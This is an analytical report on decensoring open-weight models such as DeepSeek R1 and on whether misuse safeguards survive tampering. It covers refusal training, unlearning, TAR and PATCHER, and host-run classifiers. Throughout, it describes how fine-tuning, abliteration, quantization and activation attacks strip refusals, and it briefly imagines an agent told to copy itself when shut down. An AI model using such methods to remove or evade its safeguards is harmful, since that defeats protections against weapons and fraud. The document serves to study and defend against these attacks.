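R1 1776 did less well on accuracy. The researchers got the original R1 to answer 600 of the same questions and asked two OpenAI models whether its answer or R1 1776's was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases and o3 did so in 62.5%. With 600 questions, chance alone would rarely produce even the 58% result. In one case, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither, and the original R1 described his history correctly.

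These figures are preferences between pairs of answers, so they don't show how often either model was wrong, and AI judges also make mistakes. Still, the result is plausible, because training a model to answer every question on a subject may encourage it to invent details when it doesn't know the answer. Perplexity's tests of mathematics and reasoning wouldn't have detected these errors, which were about Chinese politics.

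Rager and colleagues found a different problem in a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. Their tool gets a model to name subjects it treats as sensitive, then uses each one to find more. For each subject, the model writes six requests and tries to answer them, and the tool counts the subject as forbidden if the model refuses at least half. They first tried the tool on Tulu 3, whose safety training data is public, and the tool found 83% of the subjects the developers had taught the model to refuse.

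In its original 16-bit form, R1 1776 refused none of the political subjects researchers had identified. When compressed to 8 bits per weight, it refused ten groups of them and answered a question about Tiananmen Square with the same apology as the original R1. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the uncompressed model but was serving customers the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

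Rager and colleagues didn't establish why compression had this effect, but rounding is a likely cause. If the largest weight in a group is 1, an 8-bit format might store every weight in the group as a multiple of 1/127, or about 0.0079. If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.503 to 0.506, both values would round to 64/127, or about 0.504, and the change would disappear. Fine-tuning makes many small changes, and rounding erases only those that aren't large enough, so a compressed model can partly revert to the original.

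People compress models to reduce the memory they need. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes, too much for a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits it takes 70 gigabytes and just fits. Many users will therefore run a version that the developer never tested, and compression could undo the repair even for a cooperative user.

The two research groups got different results for the model that Perplexity repaired. DeepSeek had made it by training a 70-billion-weight Llama model on R1's answers, a process called distillation. Naseh and colleagues found that it censored only 0.15% of their questions, but Rager and colleagues found that it refused every group of politically sensitive subjects they tested. Rager and colleagues used a tool that searches for whatever a model refuses, while Naseh and colleagues used a fixed list of questions, mostly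 from Reddit and Twitter, that a different model had censored. A developer who relied on the fixed list might have decided that the model needed no repair.

### Success in a new model, residue in old ones

In July 2026, Albergotti reported the most optimistic recent result, which came from CTGT. CTGT also used distillation, training a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found that the new model did not adopt DeepSeek's censorship. The researchers tested it with 152 pairs of similar prompts, only one of which mentioned China in each pair, and four AI judges from different companies scored the answers. The pairs were useful because a model that is vague about every government would otherwise seem to be protecting China's.

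This is evidence about building a new model, and the published DeepSeek weights are as censored as before. CTGT tested one pair of models and couldn't explain the result. The company also sells distilled models, although it says they don't come from Chinese models.

The result may depend heavily on what the new model learned from. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan added. With 30 of these, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. So distillation can pass on censorship in the examples. CTGT designed its model for financial work, so its examples may have contained little politics. A company that distilled a general-purpose chatbot from DeepSeek would have to check its data much more carefully.

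Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them Chinese originals and others built on Chinese models. None was entirely free of what they call information guidance, and no attempt to remove it had fully succeeded. They think the cost of retraining is probably why. One of the models was NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia that the company Zetrix built on DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers asked about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", NurAI gave a balanced answer. When they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.

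One typo is weak evidence, since the researchers asked each question at most three times. Their judgments of soft propaganda are also debatable. A model asked whether Xi Jinping is a good president answered that some people value economic growth while others criticise limits on civil liberties. The researchers object to this answer, but many readers would accept a similar one about an American president. Asking each model the same question about several countries would have made the case stronger.

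Even so, the study covers slanted answers, which most developers' tests leave out. People had already published "abliterated" versions of DeepSeek, with the refusals removed, and the China Media Project found that these still slanted their answers. Fine-tuning can clearly stop a model from refusing political questions, but the evidence that it can remove the slant from all of the model's answers is weaker. The Qin Yongmin answer also suggests that a repair can introduce new errors.

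### Effects on refusals of dangerous requests

A model may use much the same internal process to refuse a question about Tiananmen Square and a request for a bomb recipe. If so, training that weakens one refusal could weaken the other. Albergotti draws this conclusion from the CTGT study and warns that if censorship is easy to remove, other guardrails are too.

Carelessly chosen training data would make the problem worse. Naseh and colleagues examined a public set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many of these were harmful requests with a Chinese setting. Training a model to answer the whole set in order to remove censorship would also teach it to help with harmful requests. To keep such requests out of their own collection, the researchers dropped any prompt that one of three American models classified as unsafe.

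Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1, R1 and R1 1776 on 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard test that covers areas such as cybercrime and chemical and biological threats. MAI-DS-R1 produced at least 50% less harmful content than either of the other two. A developer can therefore remove political refusals and strengthen safety refusals in the same model.

But Microsoft trained on its 110,000 safety examples at the same time, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing censorship. The original R1 probably had little protection to lose, judging by how badly an updated version did in CAISI's jailbreak tests. HarmBench also includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, so an overall score is a weaker measure of serious harm than it might seem.

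Rager and colleagues provide some independent evidence. Their compressed R1 1776 still refused requests about weapons and explosives, cybersecurity, human trafficking and self-harm. It no longer refused requests about drugs, academic cheating and environmental destruction, which DeepSeek's model refused and the original Llama answered. This suggests a mild loosening, but the compressed model had also regained its political refusals, so the uncompressed one may be looser.

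| Model | Evidence on refusals of dangerous requests |
|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Perplexity's model page gives no figures; Rager and colleagues found most safety refusals intact in a compressed version |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Microsoft reports at least 50% less harmful content than R1, after adding safety training |
| Multiverse's GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 | The company says it kept these refusals but gives no figures |
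| CTGT's distilled model | CTGT did not test them |

To test how retraining a model to remove censorship affects its safety, a developer could train one copy on political examples alone and another on political and safety examples together, then give both copies and the original the same dangerous requests. This would cost little beyond the retraining. Until someone publishes such a test, hosts should run their own safety tests before switching to an uncensored model.

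### The same method in reverse

In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, another retrained version of R1. They wanted it to avoid toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content, according to *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025). DeepSeek doesn't appear to have taken part. Because R1's weights were public, Huawei and the university could add restrictions, just as Perplexity could remove them.

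DeepSeek-R1-Safe reportedly blocks nearly 100% of threats in 14 common categories and scores within 1% of R1 on tests of knowledge, mathematics and handling hypothetical situations. For their uncensored models, Perplexity also claimed equal performance, and Multiverse reported changes of one to three points on most of its tests. Capability scores therefore don't show whether someone has added censorship to a model or removed it. Headline safety scores may not show this either. If the 14 categories count a refusal to criticise the government as a success, as they would under China's rules, a model can score higher by becoming more censored.

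Adding censorship takes little data. Naseh and colleagues used 30 examples about Taiwan, which made up about 3% of the training set, and the model's mathematics and science scores stayed close to those of a model trained without them. When the examples were plain refusals, ten were enough to make the model censor 98.5% of the test questions. Perplexity's 40,000 prompts average about 133 for each of its 300 topics, which is more than the 30 for Taiwan but an amount a small company could still easily manage. The comparison is rough because R1 has nearly 100 times as many weights as the Qwen model.

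In the same experiment, censorship of Taiwan spread to other sensitive subjects that weren't in the added examples. A repair aimed at specific political subjects could presumably spread too. That would be useful if it also removed censorship of subjects missing from the developer's list, but harmful if it weakened safety refusals.

Huawei's added restrictions aren't very robust either. Jackson reports that they succeed against just over 40% of jailbreaks, including role-play and coded requests, so more than half may get through. From Huawei's point of view, a user in China who wants political answers is an adversarial user. Like a developer who adds a safeguard against bioweapons, Huawei has to restrain people who can alter the weights or use a different model.

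Political censorship also appears in models built outside China. Colville and colleagues report that Indian companies built models on DeepSeek that wouldn't discuss Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. They also report that a model built on Qwen2.5 by a university in the United Arab Emirates described abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic.

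### Who decides what a neutral answer is

Perplexity describes its model as unbiased, accurate and factual, but named it after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Chinese regulators also require accurate and reliable answers, and let the Party decide which answers qualify. Perplexity and the regulators both treat neutrality as faithfulness to the facts, but disagree about who gets to establish them.

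Some of this disagreement is easier to settle than the rest. Whether the Chinese state held Uyghurs in camps is a factual question, and a model misleads its user if it gives the government's denial the same weight as the extensive evidence. Whether Taiwan ought to be independent is a question of political values, so a good answer might set out the competing claims and explain who governs the island now. R1 answers both kinds of question with only the Chinese government's claim, so a developer can remove a lot of censorship without resolving the hard cases.

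Many repairers use Western models as their standard of neutrality. Naseh and colleagues compared answers with those of o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased about China, and found that the original R1's answers were closer to it than R1 1776's were in 70% of cases. CTGT used models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as judges. Western models are a convenient standard and probably good enough to catch a flat denial in English. They are less reliable in Chinese, because GPT-4o and Claude Opus were much more favourable to China's leaders in that language.

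Western models also refuse some political requests. Osmonbekov reports that the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, asked ten commercial models for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones, even though the testers were in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests of this kind, so a company can avoid the problem. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five flyers about Xi, but because its weights are public, outsiders could retrain it as Perplexity retrained R1.

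Some developers reject one standard for everyone. Zetrix presents NurAI as an alternative to Western and Chinese models that reflects Islamic values and the priorities of developing countries. Colville and colleagues worry that such models help governments control what their citizens learn. When they asked NurAI how a gay or transgender person could protect their rights, it recommended repentance. A Malaysian user who shares the Islamic values NurAI is meant to reflect may consider that answer appropriate and an American company's answer foreign propaganda.

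Without settling this, testers can still check whether a model is consistent. They can ask for the same criticism of several governments, as the Oversight Board did, or ask the same question in several languages and compare the facts in the answers. If a model's English answer treats reports of prison abuse as true and its Arabic answer treats them as unreliable, the model fails any standard that values truth. These tests are limited because a model could be consistently wrong, and because fair answers about governments that have acted differently will also differ.

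Developers can also publish their choices. Anyone who could read Perplexity's 300 topics, its training answers and its instructions to annotators could see which political judgments it had made and retrain the model to make different ones. Open weights let people make several versions of a model, so a user who distrusts both Huawei and Perplexity can look for a third. But most people who use a model through an app or a host won't know that other versions exist, and will get whichever one the company picked.

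## Adding misuse safeguards to the weights, and whether they survive modification

Huawei's restrictions on DeepSeek-R1-Safe last only as long as users don't change the weights. The same is true of safeguards against cyberattacks or biological weapons, where a failure could do far more damage. Tampering means changing a model's weights to remove a safeguard or restore a skill that the developer took out. No safeguard can withstand unlimited tampering, because someone with enough data and computing power could train the missing skill from scratch. Researchers therefore study tamper resistance, the effort, data and computation that successful tampering requires. Developers can add safeguards by training a model to refuse harmful requests, trying to remove dangerous knowledge, or training the model against simulated tampering.

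### Refusal training

In refusal training, a developer collects harmful requests, writes a refusal for each and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. Many developers add preference training like SecAlign's, with the refusal as the good response and a helpful answer as the bad one. Both steps make the model much less likely to comply with requests that look harmful, but neither removes what it learned about pathogens or software flaws in pretraining.

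A small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals, just as a small amount creates them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model in five ways. Afterwards, harmful prompts from the HarmBench test succeeded 72.5% of the time on average. Three existing methods for making refusals more robust did no better, as harmful prompts still succeeded 74.5% to 84.8% of the time, although two of the methods used different base models.

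Results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that refusal training leaves almost no lasting protection. Meta gave the Llama 3 chat models substantial safety training, which the base versions lack. After tampering, the chat models typically scored slightly higher for harmfulness than the base models. They refused about as often as the base models but gave better answers. Larger models were no safer. After the same kind of tampering, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 out of 1 for harmfulness, while the version with 8 billion scored 0.83.

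Refusals still stop people who ask on impulse and give up when the model refuses. They also matter to a business that doesn't want its customer service bot explaining how to make explosives. But they do little to stop someone willing to spend an afternoon fine-tuning the model, or to download a copy that someone else has already altered.

### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to take the knowledge itself out of the model, so that removing the refusals would expose nothing dangerous. The developer prepares a forget set of text about the dangerous subject and a retain set of ordinary text. One widely tested method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to minimise

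L = ‖h(f) − u‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

Here h(f) is the list of activations at one layer when the model reads text f from the forget set, and u is a fixed list of random numbers. For text r from the retain set, h(r) is the list of activations in the model being trained, and h₀(r) is the list in a frozen copy of the original. Each pair of bars is the distance between two lists. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards noise, which later layers can't use. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to those of the original model, and the constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

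Researchers usually test unlearning on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material, but not the material itself. Random guessing would score 25%. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, RMU reduced Llama 3's biology score from 70.5% to 31.2%, while its score on general questions fell only from 67.3% to 65.8%. After a range of fine-tuning attacks, however, the biology score averaged 64.9%, so the attacks restored about 86% of what RMU seemed to remove.

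Some of those attacks used dangerous text, so they might have taught the model the subject again. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues for a stricter test. If a model has really lost a subject, training it on text that contains nothing about that subject shouldn't bring it back. RMU fails this test. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. The study concluded that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly hides knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in which leading methods allowed recovery rates above 88%.

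One explanation, given in the survey, is that a common unlearning method leaves the weights in a "sharp" minimum, where a small change in almost any direction undoes the unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* gives a different explanation. Existing methods make most of their changes along the directions in which a model's activations vary most, and relearning easily reverses those changes. The paper proposes a method that also separates dangerous from ordinary text along directions in which activations vary less, and finds that changes there largely survive an attack.

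Some researchers have tried to replace a model's dangerous knowledge with false beliefs, so that it confidently gives instructions that don't work. Casper and colleagues report that such edits often fail to generalise and can unintentionally change related beliefs. The edited model could also mislead a legitimate chemist who relied on it about something that matters for safety.

### Training against simulated tampering

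Tamirisa and colleagues included the tampering in the training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. It then searches for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · (average over attacks a of L_harm(a(θ))) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

The function a(θ) gives the weights an attacker would get by fine-tuning θ in a particular way, so the first term measures the model after an attack. L_harm is low when the attacked model performs badly on dangerous text. L_keep is low when the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have barely changed. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. For biology and cybersecurity, the team weighted resistance to attack four times as heavily as ordinary performance.

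Training runs as one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the program copies the current weights and simulates an attack by fine-tuning the copy for 64 steps. In the outer loop, it measures how well the attacked copy handles dangerous text and calculates which small change to the current weights would make the copy handle it worse. It applies this change to the current weights, along with a second change that protects ordinary performance, and discards the copy. The next round starts from the updated weights. The team ran 750 rounds for the experiments on dangerous knowledge.

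An exact calculation would have to trace how each starting weight affected all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift. If the attack moved the weights from θ to θ + δ, TAR calculates the best change at θ + δ and applies it at θ.

The choice of L_harm mattered. When the team rewarded weights that gave the attacker a high loss, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. The team got better results by rewarding high entropy, so that the attacked model no longer favoured the right next token. With this change, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step.

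The results looked like a breakthrough. The table shows Llama 3's WMDP scores before and after attack, averaged over up to 26 attacks, and TAR's effect on general knowledge.

| Subject | Original model | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack | General knowledge, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
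| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR lowered the model's score on general questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which few commercial developers would accept. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

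### Outside tests of tamper resistance

Qi and colleagues repeated some of the biology attacks on the TAR team's published weights, using the team's own code. They ran each of three attacks five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. The best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the level of the undefended model. The TAR team had reported two of those attacks as complete failures. Other small changes to the settings made the attack succeed consistently.

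TAR's headline figures were averages, which are a poor guide to security because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. If nine attacks leave a model scoring 25% and a tenth raises its score to 65%, the average is only 29%, but the attacker has a model that scores 65%. The attacks also weren't very diverse. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset.

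TAR also failed the stricter test of unlearning. Its biology score largely recovered after training on the retain set, which is text that the method was supposed to leave alone. The first published version revealed some of its knowledge even without tampering. It scored about 25% in the standard test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the questions in Llama's chat format and read the full answers. The second version fixed this but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked mainly by destabilising the start of the attacker's training, which is close to the behaviour that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to prevent.

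RepNoise, an earlier defence that also turns activations into noise, was no more durable. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could undo much of the refusal behaviour.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would state which kinds of tampering it had withstood and how long each attack lasted.

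Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have confirmed tamper resistance for at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning, although developers of defences often report thousands. Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three 8-billion-weight models, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Two defences reduced the Llama models' scores on a hard general-knowledge test to 7–9%, about the level of guessing, and the models were still harmful after tampering. Four others left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the Llama chat model and Qwen3. One defence, TAR, reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

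Defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, the harmfulness of an attacked Qwen3 model fell from 0.56 to 0.07, while that of a Llama base model fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. A company might do something similar to its own model by fine-tuning it on customer messages without removing the abusive ones. A defence that is useless against a determined attacker could therefore still help people avoid damaging their own model's safeguards by accident.

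*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or activations, without changing any weights and with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes. On models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Hossain and colleagues found that one such attack on activations was milder than fine-tuning, but a claim of tamper resistance based only on fine-tuning would not cover it.

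### Distillation and a newer defence

If unwanted knowledge survives in a model's weights, a developer could try training a new model from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate an ideal one that had never seen the unwanted material. Even this model regained the unwanted abilities after a few steps of fine-tuning, so correct outputs did not prove that the knowledge was gone from the weights. The team then trained a student model, starting from random weights, to imitate a model that had undergone unlearning. The student learned the useful skills without the unwanted ones because it learned only from outputs that no longer displayed them. CTGT's distilled model may have avoided DeepSeek's political censorship for a similar reason.

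Training a student from random weights takes much of the work of building a new model, so Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called UNDO. It adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model, then trains the copy to imitate the version without noise. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge, but it also damages useful skills that training must then restore. They report that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP. For a model the size of Kimi K3, UNDO would need at least the 560 accelerators that full fine-tuning takes, probably for much longer than an ordinary repair.

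*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, tries to make TAR's approach cheaper and stronger. Its method, PATCHER, simulates a long attack, records the total shift δ in the weights, and then trains the model to minimise

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is low when the model responds safely. The model therefore has to be safe both as published and after the recorded shift. PATCHER saves computation by using the same δ for many training steps. If an attack takes 500 steps, simulating a new one for each of 100 defence steps would take 50,000 attack steps, while reusing a single attack takes 500.

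PATCHER reportedly reduced successful attacks by 53% to 68% compared with the next best method, but those figures are for the most favourable of three sets of harmful training data. On one benchmark, harmful prompts succeeded 18%, 37% and 71% of the time with PATCHER after the model was trained on each of the three sets, compared with 56%, 68% and 76% with the best alternative. The reduction for the last set was only 6%. Across all the benchmarks, between 16% and 71% of harmful prompts still worked with PATCHER.

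PATCHER's developers ran the main tests themselves, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. In the same comparison, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training on every measure, but this may reflect how well it transfers to a small model as much as its value. Judging by these results, PATCHER is a real improvement, but TAR's original results also looked strong until other people tested it.

### What tampering costs

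Casper and colleagues note that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They presumably mean small models like those in most of these studies. Training an adapter of the kind Meta-SecAlign uses costs about $170 for the 70-billion-weight Llama, and there is no reason to expect an adapter that removes refusals to cost much more.

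Training an adapter for Kimi K3 would be more expensive. With compressed weights, it takes at least 23 accelerators, which cost about $69 an hour in total at $3 each. A ten-hour run would cost roughly $690, and trying 40 different settings, as Hossain and colleagues did with small models, would cost about $28,000. A criminal group could afford either. It might have more trouble finding connected machines and people who know how to train a model of that size.

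Data may be a larger obstacle for some kinds of tampering. Removing refusals takes few examples, which anyone could write. To restore biological knowledge that had actually been removed, an attacker would need suitable text and enough expertise to judge whether the model's answers were right. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much this would hinder attackers in practice.

Defenders also have the harder task, because they have to anticipate many kinds of attack without making the model worse for other users, while an attacker needs only one that works. Once somebody has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, other people only have to download and run it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release. They argue that it is far too early to dismiss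 tamper resistance and unlearning, and call for more investment in both. The research is young enough to justify that, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model now can't count on future progress.

### Biology, cybersecurity and autonomy

A safeguard does the least damage to a model's useful abilities when the dangerous ability is separate from them. Making biological weapons depends partly on specialist knowledge that programmers, translators and most office workers never use. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole areas of science from the training data can produce more durable safeguards, but removing examples of simpler tendencies such as toxicity doesn't. This finding supports the view that biological knowledge is partly separable, although it concerns data filtering before release.

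The separation is only partial. Vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge as someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the second TAR model had trouble with harmless biology questions, which shows that a safeguard can also hinder legitimate work. A model that lacks the dangerous knowledge may still be able to use it if someone puts a scientific paper containing it in the prompt.

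Cyber skills overlap much more with ordinary work. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice a mistake, predict how the program will behave and correct failed attempts, much as a good programmer does when fixing a bug. If unlearning removed facts about known attacks but left these skills intact, a strong coding model might still work out an attack. Few programmers would want a model that had lost the skills too. Security teams would also lose help with defence, as Hugging Face did when American models declined to analyse the attack on it.

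TAR's results seem to contradict this, since general-knowledge scores fell by 7.5 points in the cybersecurity experiment and 12.6 in the biology one. But WMDP's multiple-choice questions test what a model knows about cybersecurity, not whether it can break into a system, and the general-knowledge questions, also multiple-choice, didn't measure programming. A fairer comparison would test exploit development and ordinary coding before and after unlearning.

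Autonomy misuse means using an agent to pursue a harmful goal over a long period with little supervision. Someone might tell an agent to run thousands of fraudulent conversations, or to copy itself to new machines whenever an operator shuts it down. These tasks require planning, using tools and recovering from errors, which a useful office assistant also needs to do when booking a complicated trip, so there is no obvious text to put in a forget set.

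| Misuse | Abilities it needs | Legitimate work with the same abilities | Evidence on safeguards in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Specialist knowledge of pathogens and laboratory methods | Medicine and vaccine research | Unlearning lowers test scores, but tampering restores them |
| Cyberattacks | Reading code, finding flaws, writing and testing programs | Software development and defence | Similar results, but only on multiple-choice questions |
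| Harmful autonomous action | Planning, using tools, recovering from errors | Almost any work by an agent | Not tested in the tampering studies above |

None of the studies of unlearning or tamper resistance above tested a safeguard against autonomy misuse. Tamirisa and colleagues covered dangerous knowledge and harmful requests. The harmfulness scores in Hossain and colleagues' study and in the PATCHER tests were based on answers to harmful prompts. A model could do well on all of these tests and still carry out a long fraud one step at a time.

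Two existing methods come close to addressing autonomy misuse. One is training for controllability, but this protects the operator, who in these cases is the person causing harm. The other is training a model to refuse harmful tasks that it would carry out as an agent. These refusals are as easy to remove as any others, and the operator can often avoid them by dividing a job into steps that look harmless or, as with GLM-5.2, by not stating a malicious purpose.

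### The version-choice argument

Suppose researchers found a safeguard that nobody could remove. A developer who added it to a model that was already public would face another problem, because an adversary could simply keep using the old version. Let H(v) be the most harm that an adversary could do with version v, after any tampering they can manage. If both versions are available, the harm open to the adversary is

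max(H(old), H(new))

If H(old) is 60 on some scale and the safeguard reduces H(new) to 10, the maximum is still 60. Publishing another version cannot lower the maximum, because it adds an option without removing one. It can raise the maximum, because developers often combine fixes with improvements in ability. If an adversary could strip the safeguard from a better model and reach 75, the maximum would rise to 75.

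The argument is valid, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether the old version stays available, whether adversaries look for it and can run it, and whether it remains as dangerous as it was. Continued availability is the safest of these assumptions for any popular model, because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

Many people who misuse a model won't look for an older one. If 1,000 people a year asked a hosted model for help with a scam and 900 gave up when it refused, the safeguard would stop 900 attempts, even though a determined person could still do as much harm with the older model. That remaining risk matters more when a single success could be catastrophic. If 100 people wanted help with a biological weapon and 90 gave up, the other ten would probably include the most determined and capable. The tendency to give up is therefore a better reason to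 add safeguards against fraud than to rely on them against biological weapons.

Hosting costs also limit who can choose which version to use. Most people can use a model as large as Kimi K3 only through a host, so if every host moved to the safer version, they would struggle to get the old one. But an adversary needs only one host that still offers the old version, or enough money to rent the machines to run it. Costs are a much weaker barrier for small models, which run on hardware that people already own, and the cost of running large models falls over time.

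Old models become less useful as newer ones appear and the world changes. This helps most in cybersecurity. Once developers fix the flaws that an old model can find and users install the fixes, the model's attacks work only on systems that nobody has updated. Dangerous biological knowledge loses its value more slowly, because nobody can patch a whole population against a pathogen. Measures outside the model can reduce the harm in both cases. Özcan and colleagues suggest stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure and stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders. These measures would lower H for every version, including the old ones.

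The available harm also depends on other developers' models. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. On that reasoning, publishing it would hardly change the maximum available harm. Özcan and colleagues object that every release raises the baseline for judging the next one. A series of small increases could add up to a large one without any developer crossing its own threshold.

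Developers also need to measure H after tampering, but most don't report doing so. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which provides software for such tests, found no sign in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers run rigorous safety evaluations.

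The best reason to develop fixes after release is that developers can build them into the next model. Suppose the old model has an H of 60 and the next, more capable one would have an H of 90 without new safeguards. If a lasting safeguard reduces the new model's H to 20, the maximum across both models stays at 60, and the old model gradually loses its value. The developer can't undo the first release but can avoid adding to the harm. This works only if the safeguard survives tampering. If an attacker can remove it and raise the new model's H to 85, the maximum is only 5 points lower than it would have been without the safeguard.

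## Safeguards run by whoever hosts the model

A host's customers send requests to its machines and get answers back, without ever holding the weights. The host can check both the requests and the answers. Because these checks run in software separate from the model, customers can't remove them by fine-tuning, and the host can change them at any time.

### Classifiers that read the text

An input classifier reads a request before the model does, and an output classifier reads the model's answer before the customer gets it. Both are usually small language models that a developer has fine-tuned to estimate the probability p that a text is harmful. The developer collects examples, gives each a label y of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and trains the classifier to minimise

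−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the classifier gives a harmful example a 0.9 probability of being harmful, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives the same example a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, so training adjusts the weights much more. The host then chooses a threshold above which it blocks the text or checks it more closely. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless text from innocent customers.

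An output classifier can catch a dangerous answer to a request that looked harmless. But many services send answers a few words at a time, so the classifier has to judge unfinished text and may stop an answer halfway. On Moonshot's website, Kimi K2 Thinking began an answer about Xinjiang that was then replaced with a refusal, probably by a filter like this.

Anthropic described one of the best-tested systems, Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025. A language model wrote the classifiers' training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. The added cost depends mostly on the classifier's size. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a classifier as capable as the model it monitors could double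 the cost of each request.

Updating a classifier is much cheaper than repairing a large model. At $3 an hour per accelerator, Meta-SecAlign's adapter for an 8-billion-weight model would cost about $12 to train, and a classifier of that size shouldn't cost much more. The host only needs to test which requests and answers the new classifier blocks. The main model hasn't changed, so the host doesn't need to check whether the update has made it worse at programming or brought out harmful behaviour.

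### gpt-oss-safeguard and policies written by the operator

An ordinary classifier learns one policy from labeled examples, so a host that changes its policy has to relabel the examples and train again. In October 2025 OpenAI released an alternative called gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. The host writes a policy in plain language, and the model reads it along with the text to be judged, reasons step by step and gives a verdict. To change the policy, the host only has to edit its wording.

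Safeguards run by the host suit subjects such as cybersecurity, where which requests a model should fulfil depends on the customer. A host that serves security companies could permit exploit development against a customer's own systems and forbid ransomware. A host that serves a school could forbid both. Hugging Face could have used a policy that allowed its staff to analyse the attack on its systems.

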